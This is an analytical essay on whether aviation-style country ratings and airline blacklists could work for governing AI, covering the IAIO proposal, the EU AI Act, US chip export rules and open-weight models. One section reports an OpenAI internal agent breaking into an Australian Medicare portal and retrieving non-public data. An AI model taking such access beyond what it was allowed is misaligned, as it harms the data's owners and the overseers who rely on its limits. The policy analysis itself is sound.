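Even a large reduction in accidents would be hard to detect in a single country. Suppose a country has five fatal accidents in the ten years before a ban, and the ban halves the risk. The expected number in the next ten years would be 2.5, but only a decade with none would differ significantly from the one before. If the risk had not changed, the chance that all five accidents would fall in the first decade is 3 per cent (0.5⁵). With one accident in the second decade, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 11 per cent, too high to rule out luck.

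The chance of a decade with no fatal accidents, when 2.5 are expected, is:

e^(−2.5) ≈ 8%

A researcher would therefore miss the improvement about 92 per cent of the time.

It is also easy to make the opposite error and give sanctions too much credit. They often follow a run of crashes, and any such run is partly bad luck, so accidents tend to fall afterwards even if nothing else changes. Indonesia's record since 2007 has both problems.

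A better study would pool all the countries that the FAA and the EU have sanctioned, leave out the crashes that prompted the sanctions, and compare the remaining accidents with those in similar countries that weren't sanctioned. Until there is good evidence of this kind, the case for sanctions rests on two weaker claims, that some sanctioned governments improve their oversight and that countries with better oversight tend to have fewer deaths. Both are probably true, but they don't show how many accidents a typical ban prevents.

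A ban could even make some flights more dangerous. People from affected countries told the Commission's consultants that lost revenue can make it hard to pay for safety improvements. Some banned cargo operators have also moved their aircraft to more lenient registries.

### Objections to sanctions by large markets

One objection to ratings and bans is that the United States and the EU judge other countries outside ICAO, although ICAO sets the standards. The usual reply is that somebody has to enforce the standards, and ICAO cannot. In 2010 the European Commission proposed that ICAO's Council set a level of risk above which it would advise all members to stop accepting a country's airline certificates. The Commission noted that this would in effect create a worldwide list of banned airlines, but ICAO has no such list.

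The reply is sound, but it doesn't remove the imbalance of power. Before the EU had a common list, some governments retaliated against airlines from the European countries that had banned their carriers. The 2019 evaluation lists as an advantage that retaliating against the whole EU is harder. This protects justified bans, but it also makes mistaken ones easier to impose. Some countries outside Europe copy the EU list, so a mistake can spread to them.

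Another objection is the cost to poor countries. A listed airline pays more for insurance and finds it harder to borrow, and its country may lose tourists. Manuela and Vera put the Philippines' loss at about $450 million a year between 2008 and 2012, or 16 per cent of its tourism income, though that estimate may include some effects of the financial crisis. By contrast, the Commission estimates that running the Air Safety Committee cost about €2 million over ten years.

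The Commission answers that countries have to pay for a working authority anyway, since ICAO's standards require one. This justifies the cost of reform, but not the losses countries suffer while waiting for officials to confirm it. A six-month delay costs the EU almost nothing, but a banned country may lose a tourist season. Warning governments privately before a ban avoids some of this harm, and the Commission says it now gives such warnings regularly.

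The passengers most at risk may gain the least from bans. The Commission conceded in 2010 that banned airlines continue to fly in other parts of the world. Nepal's airlines have been on the list since 2013, according to AirlineRatings' *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*, but still carry passengers between Nepali towns every day. A European tourist can look up the list and perhaps travel another way, but many Nepalis have no other quick way to cross the mountains.

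The EU and the United States have no legal power over these domestic flights, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to stop the flights. They can only influence the government that does. A ban therefore helps domestic passengers only through the reforms it brings about, and in more than half of the countries under a general EU ban in 2009, those reforms have still not been enough to end it.

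## Which AI rules and proposals resemble these tools?

No international body audits how well governments supervise AI companies. One detailed proposal would create such a body, modeled on ICAO, but the rules in force apply to companies, computer chips or individual services.

| Measure | What officials judge | What they can restrict | Closest aviation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed International AI Organization | A government's supervision of AI companies | Trade with the whole country | ICAO audits combined with country-wide EU bans |
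| EU AI Act | A company and its AI | Access to the EU market | EASA's permit for foreign airlines |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Where a data centre's customers have their headquarters | Supplies of advanced chips | The check on an airline's principal place of business |
| National bans on AI services | One service | Its use in one country | A ban on a single airline |

### An ICAO for artificial intelligence

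*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. The IAIO would exclude military AI and focus on "frontier" models, general-purpose systems capable enough to endanger public safety.

Each country's own regulator would do the daily work. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would license:

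- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, a threshold that would change as training methods improve
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects

The IAIO would check that the country had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. If it found, for example, that a regulator approved models without evaluating their risks, it would refuse to certify the country, and certified countries would stop importing AI from there. They would also refuse goods that depend on this AI, such as a car with driving software trained in the uncertified country. They could also stop selling the country advanced chips and AI models. Even careful companies there would lose access to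 these markets, just as well-run airlines do under a general EU ban.

Governments often hesitate to punish another country because each bears the cost of its own sanctions while all share the benefit. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Sanctions would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. ICAO's members have no such duty and may ignore a significant safety concern. The stricter agreement would be harder to launch, however, and if one large market left, others could follow.

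As evidence for using trade, the proposal cites a 2022 study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But trade treaties may work because governments profit from trade itself, so the finding doesn't show that trade penalties would make a safety agreement work.

### What the proposal takes from aviation and banking

Trager and colleagues borrow from ICAO the practice of auditing governments and leaving any punishment to national authorities. They write that the FAA can prohibit a non-compliant country's airlines from operating in the United States. In practice, the FAA's Category 2 rating lets existing flights continue, so the EU's list of banned airlines is a closer precedent for the import ban they propose.

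Evaluators for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, examine whether a country's authorities carry out its laws and assess the whole system against 11 desired outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak measures on a public "black" or "grey" list. The IAIO would probably use a similar test of outcomes. This could avoid a weakness of ICAO's overall score, in which good laws can make up for poor enforcement.

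Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their AI companies, which would save them the cost of a full technical agency, but they would still have to impose penalties themselves. The IAIO would also help countries build their own regulators. Trager and colleagues give the example of Kyrgyzstan, where ICAO and experts from several countries resolved a significant safety concern after a 2016 audit. The EU still kept Kyrgyz airlines on its banned list until June 2026, so help that resolves an urgent problem can leave much of a country's oversight system deficient.

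### Who would control the organisation?

Trager and colleagues expect more conflict over the IAIO than over ICAO. The great powers have similar interests in aviation safety, but they compete in AI, and some might use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets. This is one reason to leave inspections of leading companies to their home regulators.

Secrecy would also make the standards difficult to write. A limit on computing power, for example, has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but a country may not want to reveal how efficient its companies have become. The IAIO could accept a country's recommended standard without the technical reasons behind it, though other governments would then find the standard less persuasive. Leading countries could also run their own assessments, as the FAA does. If access to their markets came to depend on those assessments, an IAIO certificate would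 be worth less.

Under the proposal, the IAIO could be part of the United Nations or an independent non-profit with some board seats for the countries most advanced in AI. Trager and colleagues also consider a smaller club of like-minded countries. Its members could agree faster and share information more freely, but countries outside it would be less likely to accept its standards as legitimate.

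No government has created an IAIO, but later proposals build on the idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews Trager and colleagues' proposal among others and recommends a treaty of its own. Auditors would examine AI models above a threshold of computing power, along with their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These audits resemble EASA's assessments of individual airlines more than ICAO's audits of governments.

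### What the EU requires of foreign AI companies

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission, these separate rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

A company from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation for 10 years and cooperates with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the company breaks the rules, the representative must resign and inform the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). Inspectors can board foreign airlines' aircraft when they land in Europe, but a model can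 serve Europeans from a computer on another continent, so the representative at least gives regulators someone in the EU to question.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). According to its *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers resemble EASA's power to limit or suspend a foreign airline's authorisation. But an airline needs that authorisation before its first commercial flight to Europe, whereas a company can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval.

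The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The amendments were signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendments also banned more uses of AI and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

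The European Commission's *Article 22* also requires foreign makers of high-risk AI systems to have an EU representative. If a maker has no representative or lacks the required documents, a national authority sets a deadline for correction. If the problem persists, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market, according to the Commission's *Article 83* page. Like the document check in a ramp inspection, this check can't show that a system is safe.

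One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but those that follow it are not legally presumed to comply.

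The EU generally judges foreign airlines by ICAO's standards, which their own governments have accepted. No treaty sets a worldwide minimum for AI, so the EU judges foreign AI companies by its own law, the AI Act. The Act doesn't rate foreign governments, so a company from a country with a strong AI regulator has the same duties as one from a country with none.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

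The United States uses export licences to control who gets advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the requirement also covers these companies' subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). This had been unclear, and Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia.

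Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting chips. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and a Chinese developer used them over the internet, the chips never belonged to a Chinese company or entered China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. For each chip this figure is:

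Processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 toward the threshold of 12,000,000. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, not far from the 1,000 chips above which Trager and colleagues would license a data centre.

Several provisions make the rule harder to evade:

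- *Linked data centres:* Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.
- *Later changes of use:* A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts providing this much computing power to Chinese ones.
- *Existing customers:* Data centres that already provided it have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.
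- *Hidden owners:* The headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent company counts, and data centres must investigate indirect ownership.

Under the rule, BIS decides on applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Baker McKenzie reports that in January 2026 BIS had also ended its general presumption against selling China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, provided that buyers meet strict conditions.

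### Countries that tolerate evasion

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

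This is the closest the United States has to a Category 2 for AI, because companies face restrictions partly because of where they are. But the FAA checks whether a government supervises its airlines properly, while BIS considers whether American computing power could reach military rivals. Malaysia could have an excellent AI safety regulator and still stay on the list because of smuggling. An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, but the government never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn it.

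It is too early to measure the new rule's effects, but unnamed insiders expect delays at two Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI may have to postpone its next flagship model into 2027. That model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing others from training on their models' answers, so the chip rule can't account for the whole delay. Moonshot's estimate is a worst case, since BIS may grant some licences.

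### How renting chips resembles changing an aircraft's register

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia gets around American restrictions much as an airline can get around a strict authority by using aircraft registered in a more lenient country. In both cases, the equipment is under one country's law while the company that benefits from it is based in another. The remedies are similar too. Aviation officials can check an airline's principal place of business, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now checks where the chips' user is headquartered.

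Both remedies depend on someone finding the real user. A developer could rent through a new company with concealed owners, much as banned cargo airlines changed their names, or move to a country that BIS is not watching closely. BIS can add countries to its list of five, but operators may move faster than officials can respond, as with the EU's bans.

Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register that gives each AI chip a unique identity number. This would help officials trace a smuggled chip, much as a serial number lets an inspector trace an aircraft. To identify someone using a chip remotely, officials would also need the data centre's customer records, because the chip and its owner stay the same when the customer changes.

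The comparison has an important limit. An airline may change registers to escape a safety inspection, whereas Chinese developers rent chips abroad because the United States restricts their access on national security grounds. An airline can regain access to Europe by correcting its faults, but a Chinese developer would need a licence however good its safety practices were.

### Does anyone audit governments' oversight of AI?

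Researchers have begun to compare countries' AI rules, which is only the first part of an ICAO audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues official rules but leaves out companies' voluntary commitments, court rulings, defence and national security. Many defence rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. A catalogue of rules also cannot show whether a regulator has qualified staff or has ever punished a company, the areas where aviation authorities most often fail.

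National AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies, study and test AI models. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. That November, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes to share research and develop common testing methods. This is closer to agreeing on how to test an aircraft engine than to auditing the authority that certifies it. The network doesn't inspect its members' regulators, certify countries or restrict trade.

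### National bans on AI services

Some governments have banned particular AI services, usually over privacy, security or illegal content. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's collection of personal data to train the model, and no check on users' ages. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The companies behind it had answered questions about personal data by saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The EU also counts evasive answers like this against an airline when it considers a ban. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek suspended for about two months that year, while Australia banned it only from government devices, on security grounds.

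In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within about three weeks.

These decisions resemble bans on single airlines. A ban on security grounds may reflect distrust of the company's home government, but none of the governments that imposed these bans based its decision on an audit of the home country's regulator. Some of the bans were short because OpenAI could change ChatGPT itself, without waiting for its government to act as an airline under a country-wide ban must.

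## Would country ratings and blacklists work for AI?

Country ratings and bans could put useful pressure on a small state that hosts AI data centres. They would do little about the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, or about a model that anyone can download. An AI system can also harm people in a country where its developer has never sold it, whereas an airliner has to land in Europe to endanger passengers there.

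### Six conditions for a working ban

The aviation record suggests six conditions for effective country ratings and blacklists. Some come from bans that worked, and others from cases where a missing condition weakened a ban or a rating.

| Condition | Aviation case | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed minimum standard | The EU judges foreign airlines mostly by ICAO standards, which their own governments accepted | No |
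| An identifiable operator | After the EU banned GST Aero, its aircraft flew for another company | Yes for services that a developer runs itself, no for copied models |
| A visible crossing into the market | Air Express Algeria passed off commercial flights to the EU as private ones | Partly: chips and paid services are visible, downloads much less so |
| A market the operator cannot do without | Indonesia's airlines had no American flights to lose in 2007, and officials paid little attention to the downgrade | Only if the market is large or several countries act together |
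| A risk that arrives with the product | An EU ban keeps Nepali aircraft out of Europe but does not protect passengers in Nepal | Often not |
| A home authority able to reform | Kyrgyzstan left the EU list after its president backed reform | Small states need help; the United States and China are able but may not be willing |

A ban protects a country only if officials can identify the operator and detect when its product enters, and if keeping the product out also keeps out the risk. It leads to reform only if the operator needs the market and its home authority can correct the fault. An agreed standard helps with both aims because it specifies what the operator has to correct and makes the ban harder to dismiss as protectionism.

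Aviation doesn't always meet all six conditions either, and these few cases can't show how much each one matters.

### There is no standard to rate countries against

AI has no equivalent of ICAO's standards, and national rules differ in ways that would make a common minimum hard to write. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that Chile, France, Germany, Peru and Singapore rely only on absolute prohibitions, while others permit some uses of AI under conditions. An auditor who checked only for prohibitions would fail a country that allows a dangerous use under a very strict licence. Jurisdictions also differ on whether a safety evaluation that finds a problem has any consequences.

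Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further difficulty. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), no commonly adopted standard exists for deciding when a developer may release an advanced model this way.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the China-based World Internet Conference, is the closest thing to a country rating for AI. It sorts 24 countries into tiers using 22 indicators. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in 16 countries, but only 6 had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only 5 for reducing risks and controlling how companies deploy AI. ICAO's audits show a similar pattern in aviation, with rules well ahead of enforcement.

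The researchers say their results are not a ranking, and these would make a poor basis for a ban. They used public information and did not send auditors to regulators, so a government that publishes many plans may look better than one that quietly inspects companies. The United States and China would also be unlikely to accept grades from each other's organizations, even though a researcher at the University of Cambridge helped lead this project.

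A narrow standard may be easier to agree on. Governments could start with a rule requiring them to warn another country within 72 hours of learning that an AI system has broken into that country's computers. An auditor could check whether a country had such a rule and had ever enforced it. This would cover only a small part of AI safety, but ICAO's regular audits also covered only three areas at first.

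### Companies are easier to find than copies

If a developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, officials know who to order to stop. Italy got OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023 because the company could switch off the service for Italian users and wanted to restore it.

Some people get around such blocks by disguising their location. Whether that matters depends on the ban's purpose. If Italy wants to protect ordinary users' personal data, a block that stops 95 per cent of them achieves most of its aim. But if a government wants to keep a dangerous tool from a few criminals, the 5 per cent who evade the block probably include the people it most wants to stop. Airline bans have less of this problem because airliners are hard to hide.

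Open-weight models may have no single operator. A developer in one country can publish a model, a programmer in a second can modify it, and someone in a third can run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, and notes that nobody can monitor the copies centrally.

Advanced chips are much more like aircraft. They are expensive physical goods made by a few manufacturers, and they must cross a border to reach most of the countries that want them. That is why many proposals for controlling AI start with chips.

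### When a developer can do without a market

A company has a financial reason to obey a country's rules if obeying costs less than leaving. Suppose compliance would cost a developer $300 million a year, and three medium-sized countries each bring it $150 million in annual profit. If one country imposes the rules alone, the developer saves $150 million a year by leaving. If all three impose the same rules and one set of safety work satisfies them all, leaving all three would save it $300 million but lose it $450 million in profit, so it stays.

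These invented figures illustrate why small markets need common rules. The EU's airline list has the same advantage over the national bans it replaced. This kind of pressure works less well on a developer that gives its model away, because it may have little income to lose in any foreign country.

A ban also harms the country that imposes it. Few Europeans noticed when the EU banned Suriname's airlines, but if Australia banned the leading American AI services, thousands of its businesses would have to replace tools they use every day. Developers know that its government might therefore hesitate to carry out the threat.

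### How an American system broke into an Australian portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

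OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice it, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

An Australian ban on ChatGPT in May would not have prevented the breach, because the agent was not a product on sale in Australia and reached the portal over the internet. A country rating would probably not have helped either, because a score based on laws, staff and technical expertise would hardly have marked the United States as weak. The direct effects of the breach were minor, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, but a more capable system could do far more damage in the same way.

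The EU may have a similar gap. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. A clause about AI output used in the EU could bring them under the Act, while an exception for scientific research could exclude them. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the Medicare breach was far from catastrophic.

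Australia now plans to make access to its market depend on what companies do elsewhere. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), new standards would require all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use. The companies would also have to quickly report incidents such as misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

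This resembles EASA's permit for foreign airlines more than a country rating. It could work on OpenAI, which could lose Australian customers. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach also led to closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals, which gives Australia some influence over companies that want to build there. But a foreign developer with no Australian customers, offices or data centres would lose nothing by ignoring the rules. Australia could still prosecute it, but would need help from the developer's home government to collect a fine.

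### Governments that can reform but may not want to

Money, training and pressure can improve a weak aviation authority. The United States and China already have the money and experts to supervise their AI companies. If their supervision falls short, the cause is more likely to be a political choice, which an offer to train inspectors would not change.

The United States and China are also very hard to exclude. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's large clusters of AI chips, and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures in Gomes (2026), *The Open-Weight Paradox*. If other countries could enforce ratings only against each other, the ratings would cover about a tenth of that capacity. Aviation has seldom faced this problem, because the EU mostly bans countries whose airlines matter little to European travellers.

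A poor rating could still embarrass a powerful government or give its domestic critics an argument. But American voters may care little about a foreign assessment, especially if they see it as an attack on a successful industry.

### A small state with large data centres

A small state might host two foreign-owned data centres, each with 50,000 advanced chips and mostly foreign customers, and have three officials to supervise the whole industry. A customer could train or run a dangerous system there that its own government would have stopped. The state would earn money from the data centres and have little reason to check how they are used, much like a lenient aircraft registry.

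Chip suppliers, customers and insurers would learn from a country's poor rating that nobody reliably checks how the chips there are used. Rating countries would be manageable, because few host many chips. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud facilities in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI. Some private data centres may be in other countries, but auditors would still have far fewer governments to visit than ICAO, which has 193 member states. But the rating would have little effect unless suppliers or customers acted on it.

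A ban on AI services from the state would not work well, because users usually don't know where a service does its computing, and a dangerous customer may not sell a service at all. A ban on selling the state more chips would hurt it more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Like the FAA's Category 2 rating, this would limit growth but leave the existing risk in place, since the 100,000 chips already in the country would keep working for years.

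Permits for individual data centres look more promising. The country that supplies the chips could require each operator to identify its customers, report very large computing jobs and admit inspectors. Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

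Suppose an operator secretly uses a share *s* of its declared chips, and none of these chips replies in time. The chance that an auditor who tests *n* chips finds at least one is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 50 tests, the auditor would have a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting secret use of 10 per cent of the chips, but only a 39 per cent chance if the share were 1 per cent. The method also misses chips that the operator never declared, so inspectors would still have to count the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the technical side of such controls but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A small state, for example, might well object to foreign inspectors in its largest industry.

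Help could make the state's own supervision credible, and AI has an advantage over aviation here because a small fee on chips could pay for specialists. A fee of $20 a year on each chip would raise $2 million, enough to employ 13 specialists at $150,000 each. Operators would hardly notice it, since one advanced chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Foreign experts could train the specialists and help draft the law. A minister could still overrule the specialists to keep a large investor happy, and AI companies might still hire the best of them away.

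The state would probably respond to a combination of these measures. It could get more chips if it passed an audit, which it could do with the help it had received. This scenario comes closest to meeting the aviation conditions because the data centres are easy to find and their owners regularly need new chips from abroad.

### Open weights from a country with no rules

A developer in a country without AI rules could publish a powerful open-weight model, and other people could then find that it gives useful help with cyberattacks. The developer might charge nothing and have no foreign offices.

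A poor country rating might make careful businesses hesitate to use an open-weight model from that country, but they would learn more by testing the model itself. Unlike travellers, who cannot inspect an airline's maintenance, security researchers can download the model's weights and examine them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, made independent safety research of this kind possible.

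A ban could stop well-known websites from distributing the model and companies from building it into their products, but it could not remove the copies people already have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers cannot roll back all existing copies of published weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. If a ban had prevented 99 per cent of one month's downloads, more than 30,000 would still have taken place. Many downloads are repeats or automated, but someone with a single copy can make more. An attacker could also run the model in a third country without a ban.

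The ban would also disadvantage honest users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta objected when the United States considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in 2026. The companies argued that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use. Some of them profit from open models, so there is reason to be cautious about their motives, but their argument applies to any ban that law-abiding companies obey and criminals ignore.

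Regulators could not use a permit requirement to control this developer, which has no sales to lose. They could still require cloud companies that offer the model, or a hospital that wants to use it, to test it and add safeguards first. This would reduce accidents in ordinary use but would not affect someone who runs a private copy. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but Gomes points out that smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, may fall below that threshold.

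Technical help is useful mainly before a model's weights are released. Foreign experts could help the country write a basic law, or test the model for a developer willing to cooperate. After the release, the help has to go to possible victims, for example to fix insecure software. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, governments may have only months to prepare before an open model has it too.

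### Do chips and large markets give enough leverage?

Supporters of chip controls argue that AI depends on a few suppliers that governments can control. Belfield finds that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. By comparison, sensitive nuclear goods, which governments have restricted for decades, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He also expects the largest training runs to become so expensive that regulators would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international council classify buyers and that national agencies then grant or refuse export licences. Because developers want each new generation of chips, a supplier could repeatedly use access to them as leverage.

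Sceptics expect restrictions to move AI use out of sight. Gomes argues that people who lose access to supervised services will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own computers. He cites an American investigation of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Belfield estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of comparable chips, so smuggling on this scale would supply less than a thousandth of them.

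Smuggling matters more for smaller models, which may still be dangerous. DeepSeek developed R1 under American export controls, and the model matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing the largest projects than at keeping last year's abilities from spreading.

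Companies also warn that strict rules will drive AI development elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this argument and quotes OpenAI's warning about "regulatory arbitrage". *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) mentions "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Relocation is a problem for a country that regulates only the companies on its own territory. However, relocating does not exempt a company from conditions on market access. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to meet the EU's rules to sell in France.

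Rival blocs could weaken that pressure. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. The United States and Britain work together in a separate network of AI institutes. Neither group certifies countries, but if each began to approve its own members, a government that failed one group's test could turn to the other for approval, chips and models. Governments could also retaliate against bans, as some did over airline bans before the EU had a common list. The United States or China could do far more harm to a country that banned their AI companies.

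The leverage is probably strong enough to change the behaviour of small states and of companies that need customers in rich countries. But the United States controls much of the access to advanced chips, and many of the developers that most need supervision are based there. It can deny chips to a carelessly run data centre in a small country, but that country has no comparable way to make the US government supervise OpenAI.
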